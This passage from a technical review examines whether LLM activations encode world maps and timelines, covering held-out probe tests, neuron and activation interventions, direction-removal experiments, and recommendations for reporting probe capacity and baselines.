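| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

When a country is held out, the error more than doubles but stays far below 0.5, the level of guessing, so the activations must contain more than a set of unrelated country markers. When a borough is held out, the probe loses almost three-quarters of its advantage over chance. On the 7B model, the New York error rises to 0.473, close to guessing. This agrees with the finding that the spelling of New York names predicts their locations about as well as Llama-2's activations do.

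However, chance is a low standard for countries. Suppose a model also has a marker for each continent. A probe trained without Peru can still learn from other countries roughly where the Americas are, and put Peruvian places there. About 30% of the places that Barenholtz sorted by continent are in the Americas. If the probe puts half of those closer to a Peruvian town's true location than it puts the town itself, the error is about 0.15. This is a rough figure, and countries near the edge of a continent could have larger errors. But it suggests that information about the continent could be enough to produce errors like the 0.164 in the table.

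Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such markers could explain their results. When they plotted the predictions for each missing country, most lay in the right direction from the average of the training data but at the wrong distance. They take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. Continent markers would produce the same pattern, because they would move the prediction for a missing African country from that average towards Africa without fixing its exact position.

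Larger models didn't consistently do better on held-out countries. The error was 0.170 for the 7B model, 0.156 for the 13B and 0.164 for the 70B. For held-out US states it stayed between 0.188 and 0.192, although the error for states in the training data fell from 0.144 to 0.121. So at least part of larger models' improvement on ordinary tests comes from knowing which familiar region a place belongs to, which doesn't help with unfamiliar regions.

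The probes did better when a type of name was missing from the training data. The main exception was songs, films and books, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still put these works in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark think it shifted the dates of a missing type because the types are spread unevenly over time. The test shows that cities and landmarks share some directions in the activations, but it doesn't rule out country markers, since a lake in Kenya would have the same marker as a Kenyan city.

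### Position within countries and across continents

If a model has a map, it should also order places within a country. A probe's overall R² is almost useless for judging this, because only 4% of the variance in latitude and 3% of the variance in longitude lie within countries. Correlations within countries are a better guide, and for Llama-2-7B Barenholtz found only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz replaced every prediction with the average prediction for its true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the variation in the probe's predictions within countries added more error than it removed.

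This could be due to the probe rather than the model. The probe is trained to minimise total squared error, and putting a town in the wrong country usually adds far more error than misplacing it within the right one. To look at local position separately, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average activation from the activations of its places, which removes everything a linear map could predict from the country. A new probe trained on what was left had an R² of 0.01 or less, but its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

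The fall in R² is not evidence against a map. If the activations contained the exact latitude of every place, subtracting country averages would leave only each place's distance north or south of its country's average. Even a perfect probe could then explain only the 4% of the variance that lies within countries. A correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of that 4%, which gives an overall R² of about 0.012, close to the one Barenholtz found.

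The rise in the correlations is more informative, because the probe would have found nothing if the model had only markers for countries. The same weights have to work for every country, so the probe can't learn a separate rule for each. But large countries dominate the correlations because their positions are the most spread out, and markers for their states and provinces could account for much of the result. Some names even contain a state or province. When Barenholtz also removed the part of the remainder that static word vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

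Leaving out a whole continent is a harder test, since no neighbouring country on the same continent remains in the training data. Barenholtz found that every representation failed it. Across the five continents, Llama-2-7B's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than predicting the average position. These are its median errors in degrees:

| Continent left out | Latitude error | Longitude error |
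|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Americas | 26.6 | 152.5 |
| Asia | 6.5 | 70.3 |
| Europe | 34.4 | 23.6 |
| Oceania | 54.4 | 147.8 |
| None (random places left out) | 3 | 8 |

The huge longitude error for the Americas is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that represented the globe perfectly could produce an error as large as Llama-2-7B's. Suppose a model's activations contain the exact position of every place around the equator as two coordinates on a circle. A linear probe for longitude, trained on places spread evenly from 0° to 150° east, would predict about 69° east for a place at 100° west, an error of 169°. Repeating the test with three-dimensional globe coordinates as labels would avoid this problem.

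Latitude doesn't wrap around, so wrapping can't explain the probe's errors in latitude. The probe misses Oceania's latitudes by a median of 54°, even though the other continents include places as far south as most of Oceania. One possible reason is that Australia and New Zealand share a language and institutions with Britain, Canada and the United States, which all lie far to the north. A probe trained without Oceania could learn to associate signs of an English-speaking country with northern latitudes. If a single direction in the activations tracked latitude clearly across the whole world, the probe should have used that direction instead.

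The results therefore support only a weaker version of the map claim. Llama-2's activations group places by country and region, reflect some of the relations between countries, and contain some information about position within them. But no one has shown a coordinate system that a probe can learn from four continents and apply to the fifth. The results fit Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture of a mesh of local reference points better than the idea of one direction for latitude and another for longitude.

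### Dates

The evidence for a timeline is better. Leaving out a century raised the 70B model's error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119, so the probe can't depend on a separate marker for each century. The results for missing periods also improved with model size, unlike those for missing countries. For headlines from a missing year, the error fell from 0.264 in the 7B model to 0.200 in the 70B.

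When a century is held out, the training data usually still includes the centuries on either side of it. Barenholtz tested longer gaps by dividing the death years into five periods with equal numbers of people. On Llama-2-7B, the median error was 108 years for people who died between 1386 and 1599 and 97 years for those who died between 1600 and 1814, both close to the 101 years for a random split. The error rose to 509 years for deaths before 1151 and 337 years for deaths after 1814, the two ends of the timeline, where the probe had to extrapolate.

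On random splits, fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles predicted year of death almost as well as Llama-2-7B did, but when whole periods were left out of the probe's training data, their R² was −0.27, compared with 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B. The language models' activations seem to arrange periods in a more regular order, which a probe can use to predict dates in a period it wasn't trained on.

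The timeline is coarse, however. The probe's predictions separate medieval figures from Victorian ones but barely distinguish a death in 1810 from one in 1890. Within centuries, the predictions from Llama-2-7B had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true years. Removing century averages from the activations raised this to 0.13, a much smaller improvement than the one for places within countries.

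### Why a model may not use what a probe finds

Even a perfect map in the activations might not affect the model's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a network can encode information its task doesn't require. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs of sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then probed the networks for the tense of sentences in both past and present.

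In a network that adds up word vectors, the probe identified the tense 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the network had trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the network started with. When the network trained on ordinary data, starting with random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

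Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to check whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but every probe they tried, from 10 to 1,000 units per layer, could detect it well above chance. Restricting the probe therefore didn't stop it from detecting irrelevant information. Making the network smaller did reduce the amount of irrelevant information.

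One way to test use is to remove the information and see whether the model's output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it used, then trained a new probe on what remained and removed its directions too. They repeated this until a linear probe could do no better than always guess the most common label. For a probe that uses a single direction, with unit vector u, each removal is

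a′ = a − (a·u)u

which leaves the activation with no component along u. BERT then had to predict each word from the altered activation. Before the removal, it was right 94% of the time, because it had seen the word in its input.

Removing information about detailed parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. This removed 585 of the activation's 768 dimensions, but removing 585 random directions lowered accuracy only to 56.5%. A linear probe could identify where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information raised BERT's accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy, although six is too few to measure a correlation well. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so a test at one layer can miss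 information that the model uses at another.

### Changing single neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark tested directly whether Llama-2-7B uses the neuron in layer 19 that tracks the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences stating that a work by a named artist "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value for every token while the model ran, and repeated this with other values. Changing the neuron's value was enough to change the predicted decade for each of the three works they tried, a song, a film and a book.

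This is stronger evidence that the model uses the information than any probe score, because the neuron belongs to the model and the researchers trained nothing to produce the effect. But three famous works are too few to show how reliably the neuron controls dates. Holding a neuron at an unusual value also shows how it can change the output, but not how much the model normally depends on it.

To measure how much the model normally depends on four neurons, Gurnee and Tegmark set them to zero, one at a time, while running the model on Wikipedia articles about places and recent works. For each neuron, they listed the ten contexts in which this most increased the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token.

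For one space neuron, all ten contexts concerned climate, and seven led up to a code in the Köppen climate classification. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, which cuts the probability of the right code to about an eighth of what it was if the loss is in natural logarithms. For the other space neuron, the contexts were about Europe. In a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe", the loss rose by 2.0. One time neuron mattered most for pop music from around the early 1990s. For the layer-19 neuron, the largest increase was 1.1, and the contexts included song and album titles as well as decades.

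These lists show that the neurons affect predictions about places and periods, but not how large the effect is on average, since they contain only the ten worst cases from a large body of text. The neuron linked to Europe looks more like a marker for a continent than a coordinate. A neuron that responds strongly to Europe will correlate with latitude and longitude across the world, so the correlation alone does not distinguish a marker from a coordinate.

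### Moving cities and objects

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the positions of cities in GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict coordinates from activations, and found that MLP probes consistently did better than linear ones, unlike in Llama-2. They then changed the activation of a city's name in small steps:

a_new = a − ∂L/∂a

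L is the probe's error in predicting the city's true position, and ∂L/∂a is the direction of change in the activation a that increases this error fastest. Subtracting it from a moves the probe's prediction towards the true position, and adding it does the opposite.

After 80 such steps in the twelfth layer, GPT-Neo completed a sentence saying that the city "is located in the country of". Moving the prediction towards the truth raised the model's accuracy by 0.0018, or about one more correct answer per 550 cities. Moving it away lowered accuracy by 0.496. The average score for the right country, before the model converts scores into probabilities, rose by 0.012 in the first case and fell by 9.25 in the second.

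Chen and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the model already being close to its best performance, so that better coordinates couldn't help much. A simpler explanation is that the two edits differ greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step changes the remaining error by a fixed proportion. If that is 5%, 80 steps towards the truth shrink the error to less than 2% of its original size, while 80 steps away multiply it by about 50. An activation pushed that far may no longer resemble anything the later layers normally receive, which would lower accuracy on almost any question. Testing random edits of the same size would show how much of the fall is specific to location.

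The small improvement is harder to explain as damage, and it was consistent over 100 repetitions. Chen and colleagues also edited the middle layers to try to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires, and checked the result with a separate classifier they had trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and the score for Japan fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. So an edit in the middle layers has a geographically sensible but weak effect on the last layer.

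Even a complete success would not have ruled out country markers. In the example with Norway, Kenya and Chile, the probe's weights are (65, −2, −43), and a place in Norway has the activation (1, 0, 0). The smallest edit that lowers its predicted latitude from 65° to −43° changes the activation to about (−0.16, 0.04, 0.76). This switches off the marker for Norway and largely switches on the one for Chile, so a model with no map would then name Chile as the country.

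A better test would use a question whose answer depends on position but not on country. One could move Lyon north along the probe's direction until its predicted latitude exceeded that of Paris, then ask the model which city is further north. If the model still placed Lyon in France but reversed its answer, country markers could not explain the reversal. Davis's bet about the cities in the Atlantic needs a similar test, in which the model estimates a distance.

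Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied positions described in the text. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences like "The cup is above the table", built from 61 household objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation perfectly at all three layers they tested, and nonlinear probes scored between 97% and 100%. These scores are little evidence that the model represents space, because each sentence contains the relation in words.

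To intervene on the model, Tehenan and colleagues used the probes to derive a direction for each spatial relation. They added this direction to the activation at the last token, just before the model answered a question about where an object was, and counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the relation they had added. Of the 100 trials for each relation, all succeeded for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind", for an overall success rate of 74.3%.

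They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but "behind" is a single word and did much worse. The result is also ambiguous because a direction that makes the word "left" more likely would be scored as a success even if it moved no object. If the edit moved the cup to the left of the table, the model should also answer that the table is to the right of the cup.

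Tasks that require several steps of reasoning make this shortcut less likely. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B a starting position and a list of movements and asked for the final position. Linear probes recovered the position best in the later middle layers, with an R² of about 0.4 for the instruction-tuned models, and less well towards the last layers. Replacing activations in the middle layers with activations from a different route shifted the answers towards that route's final position. The same replacement in the last layers had little effect.

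They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, to find features that seemed to encode spatial information. Switching these off reduced accuracy by 14.5% on the movement task and by 29% on a task about which way someone is facing, while switching off other features made almost no difference. The 29% figure deserves little weight because Qwen got only 23% to 28% of those questions right to begin with, which is close to guessing, and linear probes found no information about direction at any layer.

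### Why removing one direction is not enough

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that a property is usually still present in a model's activations after a linear probe's direction is removed. A model that does just as well without that direction may therefore still use the property. Jiang removed the probe's direction from the activations of small networks trained on simple tasks, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In a transformer that tracked the depth of nested brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, probe accuracy for whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones went from 0.987 to 0.988.

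A property can survive the removal of a probe's direction because the probe's weights both pick up the property and cancel out whatever else is mixed in with it. Suppose that an activation's first component is latitude plus some unrelated quantity n, and its second is n alone. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first and recovers latitude exactly. Its direction is (1, −1), and removing that direction replaces both components with their average, which is n plus half the latitude. If n's standard deviation is a tenth of latitude's, a new probe still reaches an R² of 0.96.

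The removal can lower a network's accuracy even if the information survives. In the bracket task, removing one direction lowered the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe did as well as before. The later layers apparently relied on the form in which the depth was stored. Neither a large nor a small fall in accuracy therefore proves whether the network needed the property itself. The same applies to setting a single space or time neuron to zero, since other neurons may carry the same information.

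Jiang then repeated the removal with new probes, as Elazar and colleagues had done, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by less than 5%. Removing the whole set reduced it by between 78% and 97% in most of the networks, and removing random sets had almost no effect. For Pythia-160M, a pretrained model that Jiang adapted to the task, the average reduction was 71%, compared with 2% for random directions.

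Repeated removal also has limits. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 attempts brought the probe down to chance before Jiang had removed 256 directions. In the bracket task, the procedure removed 100 of the small networks' 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random ones also did serious damage. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find. In one small network, a linear probe fell to chance after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task, possibly because it kept the answer in a nonlinear form at that layer.

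An MLP probe doesn't solve this problem, because it has no fixed direction to remove. Its gradient gives a different edit for each activation, and a powerful probe may respond to changes that don't affect the model's later layers. The edit could then move a city on the probe's map without changing anything the model uses. Sutter and colleagues found the opposite problem with trained nonlinear maps, which can produce the expected change in the output even in a network that never learned the task.

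For places, even a thorough removal of latitude would not show whether the model uses anything beyond country markers, since a latitude probe may itself be a weighted sum of those markers. The probes that Barenholtz trained after subtracting country averages could help answer this. One could remove the directions they find, retrain them, and repeat until they no longer order places within countries, then ask the model which of two towns in the same country lies further north. If it failed on those questions but could still name each town's country, and random removals of the same size did no harm, the model would have been using local position and not just country membership.

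## How to report probe complexity

Gurnee and Tegmark found that a linear probe on Llama-2-70B predicts the positions of unseen places around the world with an R² of 0.911. That score alone doesn't show how many arbitrary labels the probe could have memorised, how much of the score could come from the spelling of the place names, or how far a typical prediction lies from the true place. Readers need a few more facts to judge the score, and most take only a line to report.

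### The probe, its data and its penalty

"Linear" and "MLP" are incomplete descriptions of a probe. A "two-layer MLP" can mean one hidden layer plus an output layer, or two hidden layers. If each hidden layer has 256 units, the second adds 65,792 parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark give the formula of their MLP probe and the number of hidden units, so readers can work out the parameter count.

A probe's parameter count means little without the number of training examples, since an unpenalised linear probe can fit any labels when it has at least as many weights as examples. The two numbers have to be compared separately for each output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* uses a "tuned lens", which rescales and shifts each component of an intermediate activation to bring it closer to the final layer's. In models with 4,096 components, the lens has 8,192 parameters and 8,176 training examples. It can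 still memorise almost nothing, because each output depends on only two of those parameters, a scale and a shift, which have to fit all 8,176 examples.

Readers also need to know how the researcher chose the penalty. In all their experiments, Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from all the others and keeps the λ with the smallest total error. For songs, films and books, those others include works by the same artist, but the test data contain only new artists. A probe can do well in cross-validation by using information that identifies the artist, so the chosen λ is probably too small for the test.

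The same mismatch affects the tests on held-out countries. Cross-validation tunes λ to predict new places in countries the probe was trained on, but the test uses places in a country it wasn't trained on. Some of the rise in proximity error for Llama-2-70B, from 0.071 to 0.164, may therefore come from too weak a penalty rather than from the activations. Choosing λ by leaving out one country at a time would show how much of the rise comes from the penalty.

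### Effective degrees of freedom

For ridge regression, even a correct parameter count misleads, because the penalty restrains some weights much more than others. *Effective degrees of freedom* take this into account:

df = Σᵢ sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + λ)

The terms are the same hᵢ that determine how well a ridge probe can fit random labels, and the sᵢ are again the singular values of the training activations after subtracting each column's mean. A direction along which the activations vary little contributes close to 0, because the probe would need a large weight to use it and the penalty discourages large weights.

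Take activations with four components and squared singular values of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1. With λ = 1,

df = 100/101 + 10/11 + 1/2 + 0.1/1.1 = 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 2.49

The probe has four weights but only about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom. With λ = 10 it has 1.5, and with no penalty it has all 4. (The constant term adds one more in each case.)

The sum also measures how strongly the probe's predictions respond to its training labels. If a researcher raises one training label by 1 and refits the probe with the same λ, the prediction for that example rises by some fraction of 1. The sum of these fractions over all training examples is the effective degrees of freedom, including one for the constant. A probe that can fit every label perfectly has a fraction of 1 for each example, so its total equals the number of examples, however many weights it has.

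Reporting λ alone isn't enough, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation in the example were ten times as large, the squared singular values would be a hundred times as large, and λ = 1 would leave 3.9 degrees of freedom instead of 2.5. Activations differ in scale between layers and models, so the same λ can be a strong penalty for one probe and a negligible one for another.

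Reporting effective degrees of freedom takes almost no extra computation. The usual shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation divides each training error by 1 minus the fraction described above, so software that uses the shortcut has already computed every fraction in the sum. The sum doesn't count the freedom a researcher gains by trying many layers or many values of λ, and the formula doesn't apply to MLP probes. To compare a ridge probe with an MLP, a researcher can train both on shuffled labels and report their training scores. For the ridge probe in the example, with 20 training examples, that score would be about 0.15.

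### Layers, tokens and seeds

Researchers usually train more than one probe, and may try every layer, several tokens and several prompts. The best of many scores is too high on average, even if all the activations are equally good. Suppose that 80 layers, the number in Llama-2-70B, contain the same information and that chance shifts each test score by about 0.01. If these errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.024 too high. Neighbouring layers are similar and share test examples, so the bias is smaller. The bias hardly matters with thousands of test places, but it could be large in a replication like Wu and colleagues', where each probe had about nine cities for testing.

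Gurnee and Tegmark plot the scores for every layer, then compare linear and MLP probes at a fixed 60% of the model's depth, so they cannot choose a favourable layer for each dataset. Garg goes further in the Othello reanalysis by dividing the games into three groups, one to fit the probes, one to choose the layer and probe type, and one to compute a single final score.

The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. For headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark got notably better scores by adding a full stop and probing the activation on it instead of on the last word. Writing names in capitals lowered the scores. A paper that tries such variants should list them all, because otherwise readers can't tell a typical result from the best one.

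Seeds matter mainly for MLP probes. Ridge regression has a single solution for given data and λ, so its score changes only with the train-test split. An MLP's score also depends on its random starting weights and the order of the training examples. On world places, the MLP probe for Llama-2-70B scores 0.015 higher than the linear one, and a few repeated runs would show whether that difference is stable.

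### Scores to report with the test score

Training scores help explain why a probe did badly. On headlines with Llama-2-7B, the MLP probe's test R² was 0.467 and the linear probe's was 0.564. If the training R² of the MLP probe was 0.95, the probe overfitted and needs a stronger penalty or more data. If it was 0.50, the training procedure failed to find a good fit, and a stronger penalty would make the fit worse.

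Reporting scores at several capacities shows whether the result depends on a large probe. For linear probes, these scores take little compute, because a single singular value decomposition of the training activations gives the solution for every λ, every number of principal components and every set of labels, including shuffled ones. The activations for all the world places at one layer of Llama-2-70B take up about 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so an ordinary computer can do the calculation one layer at a time.

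A floor shows how much of a probe's score could come from a simple description of the input. Researchers who don't calculate a floor can let others do so by releasing the exact inputs, labels and train-test split. Garg could add spelling floors to all six of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets without running a language model on them because those files were public. The reanalysis matched all 186,669 names to the original inputs token for token.

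Reports need to include errors in kilometres or years because these can't be calculated from R² alone. Pythia-2.8B and the fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles had nearly the same R² for places, but one's typical error was half the other's. R² in degrees also counts a given longitude error the same at every latitude, even though a 10° error is about 1,110 km at the equator and about 560 km at 60° north, the latitude of Oslo.

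Proximity error accounts for how crowded a region is, unlike distance error. But it depends on which other places are in the dataset, so it can't be compared across datasets. Reporting the median distance error with the proximity error addresses both problems. For dates, the median error in years can replace the median distance error.

### Where the published recommendations conflict

Hewitt and Liang recommended reporting selectivity alongside accuracy. This requires training one extra probe for each probe in the study. For names that appear only once, researchers need the extra probe's training score instead of its test score.

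Voita and Titov recommended description length. Measuring it with their online code takes about as much compute as training one more probe, because the intermediate probes train on portions of the data that roughly double in size, and these add up to about one full dataset. Pimentel and colleagues object that the result depends on the prior, the distribution over weights agreed on beforehand. A researcher could choose a prior that makes a favoured probe look simple. The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but the choice of probe and training procedure affects the result in a similar way.

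Pimentel and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of accuracy against complexity rather than only the area under it. Computing the area requires a cap on complexity, and the choice of cap can change which representation scores higher. Suppose probes on representation A score 0.8 at every complexity, while probes on B score 0.5 up to a complexity of 1 and 0.9 beyond it. With a cap of 2, the areas are 1.6 for A and 1.4 for B. With a cap of 6, they are 4.8 for A and 5.0 for B. The curves show the trade-off regardless of the cap. For MLP probes, however, each point on a curve requires a separate training run, or several if the researcher uses multiple seeds.

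Garg recommends declaring a baseline before looking at the probe scores, then reporting the floor, the ceiling and the share of the headroom recovered. If no single baseline is obviously right, a paper should report a series of baselines, each containing everything in the one before. Declaring a baseline takes no computation, and fitting decoders to the input text takes much less than running a large model.

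The Othello results show why one baseline may not be enough. The simplest baseline contains only the number of moves played and the square's position. The next adds some information about recent moves, and the richest also records who placed each disc and when. Their floors are 0.62, 0.66 and 0.80, and the linear probe for black, white and empty squares recovers 33%, 24% and −30% of the headroom above them, respectively. A researcher who chose the baseline after seeing the scores could present the same probe as a moderate success or a failure.

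Garg's own test of the space and time probes falls short of this advice. The probe scores had been public since 2023, so nobody could declare a baseline before the scores were known. The test also uses only one baseline, the spelling of the names. A nested series for places could start with spelling, then add averaged word vectors, then the vectors for Wikipedia articles. Since article vectors cover only some of the places, the researcher would have to recompute every score on that subset.

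A normalised score can also mislead when the headroom is small. In another study that Garg rechecked, a probe predicted a chatbot user's level of education with 93% accuracy, while a classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 97%. The normalised score is −1.17, which makes a gap of four percentage points look much larger than it is, so the raw scores are clearer in such cases.

Measuring how much the activations add can suggest that a representation is worse even when the share of the possible gain they recover has barely changed. When Garg gave small transformers noisier simulated data, the gain measured by conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share recovered stayed near 95%. The gain is the right measure for someone who wants to extract information from the model, and the share is better for judging how well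 the model used its input.

A report should therefore explain the zero point of a normalised score as fully as its maximum. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to estimate properties such as the slope of a trend from the internal states of models that forecast time series. They divided each probe's correlation with the true value by the correlation for a reference predictor that knew the form of the process. The result was above 0.95 in 42 of 63 combinations of model and property. Zero on this scale means no correlation, so the score doesn't show how much a probe improves on a simple baseline. The usual estimate of a trend's slope is a weighted sum of the past values, so a linear probe on the raw series could also score highly.

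None of these recommendations replaces the others. A floor doesn't limit the probe's capacity. Selectivity and description length measure how easily a probe learns the labels, but they don't show whether the input text alone would have been enough to predict them. For a linear probe on places, the adequate combination that takes the least compute is a curve over capacities, the training score on shuffled coordinates and a floor declared in advance. An MLP probe needs the same evidence, but its curve takes far more compute.

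### Reporting in practice

Garg's recheck of four influential probing studies shows how much a missing baseline can matter, although it tested the studies' results rather than how completely they reported their methods. In the study that probed for chatbot users' education, wording alone predicted every attribute about as well as the probes did. A study of whether models represent truth held up much better. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier trained on the wording of the same statements was 49% accurate, about the same as guessing.

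Three papers from 2026 report MLP probes in quite different ways. *Steerable but Not Decodable* is the most careful. It tests whether, when adding a vector to a model's activations makes the model perform a simple task, such as giving the opposite of a word, the model's intermediate layers contain the answer. In ten cases the added vector worked, but applying the model's own output step to its intermediate layers didn't reveal the answer. An MLP probe found the answer in five of these cases.

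The paper pairs this probe with a control task and, as a result, rejects six apparent successes. All six involved naming the colour of an object, and the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses more than 82% of the time. Most objects have one of a few common colours, so a probe can score well by always listing those. The paper also gives training scores beside the test scores. It describes the five remaining cases only as "invisible to every decoder we tried". This caution is appropriate because each task has just 60 to 95 word pairs, so a probe could fail for lack of data even if the answer was there.

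Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, report much less about their MLP probes. They described a series of turns to language models and used linear probes to test whether the activations contain the direction the viewer ends up facing. The linear probes identified each separate turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but did much worse on the final direction. A footnote gives no scores for the MLP probes, but states that they led to the same conclusions in preliminary experiments and refers readers to an appendix.

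The scores matter because the final direction is a nonlinear function of the turns. Suppose there are two turns, each of 0° or 180°. The viewer ends up facing backwards if exactly one of them is 180°, and no weighted sum of the two turns can separate that case from the others. An MLP probe could compute the answer from two stored turns even if the model never did. If the MLP also scored low, the activations probably don't contain all the turns in an accessible form. If it scored high, the model may have stored the turns without combining them. "The same conclusions" could describe either result, as long as both probes' scores rose and fell across the layers in the same way.

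Chu and colleagues used only an MLP probe to decode coordinates in Los Angeles and London, which suits their aim of measuring how much location information is available. They give the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and they repeat the test on five random splits. But they don't report the number or size of the probe's hidden layers, results from a linear probe for comparison, or a control with random labels.

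Their data make these omissions more serious. The probing prompts described Airbnb listings without giving coordinates, so the probe couldn't read the answer from the input. But one listing can supply several descriptions, all with the same coordinates, and a random split can put some in the training data and others in the test data. An MLP could then match a test description to a listing in its training data. Chu and colleagues held out some blocks of each city for their main experiments, and the same split would have worked for the probe.

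The probes had lower errors on the fine-tuned models than on the originals. Since the same method was used on both, this is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning made location easier to recover. It is weak evidence for the paper's further claim that the activations became more spatially organised, because an MLP can also recover coordinates from a disorderly arrangement.

### The world-map score as a completed report

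The table applies the reporting items to Llama-2-70B and world places. "Published" refers to Gurnee and Tegmark, and the spelling floor comes from Garg. "Missing" means neither Gurnee and Tegmark's main text nor Garg's reanalysis gives the figure.

The most important missing figure is the probe's effective degrees of freedom, which could be almost 8,192 for each coordinate or only a few hundred, depending on λ. The test score rules out simple memorisation of places in both cases, but a probe with more degrees of freedom could more easily store a separate position for each country. Anyone who reruns the model on the released names could calculate this figure, along with the training score and the median distance.

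| Item | Llama-2-70B, world places | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the main probe | Linear, fitted by ridge regression | Published |
| Parameters | 16,386 for two coordinates | Calculated from the published method |
| Activation size | 8,192 components | Published |
| Number of places | 39,585 in total | Published; the training–test split is in the released data |
| Choice of λ | Leave-one-out on the training data | Published |
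| Value of λ | – | Missing |
| Effective degrees of freedom | – | Missing |
| Layer | All layers plotted; 60% of depth for the scores below | Published |
| Token | Last token of the name | Published |
| Variation over splits or seeds | – | Missing |
| Training R² | – | Missing |
| Test R², linear probe | 0.911 | Published |
| Test R², MLP probe with 256 hidden units | 0.926 | Published |
| MLP training settings | – | Missing |
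| Scores at lower capacities | Curve over the number of principal components | Published |
| Training R² on shuffled coordinates | – | Missing |
| Spelling floor | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | Added in 2026 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.77, with the ceiling set to 1 | Added in 2026 |
| Nested baselines | – | Missing |
| Proximity error, country in training data | 0.071 | Published |
| Proximity error, country left out | 0.164 | Published |
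| Median error in kilometres | – | Missing |
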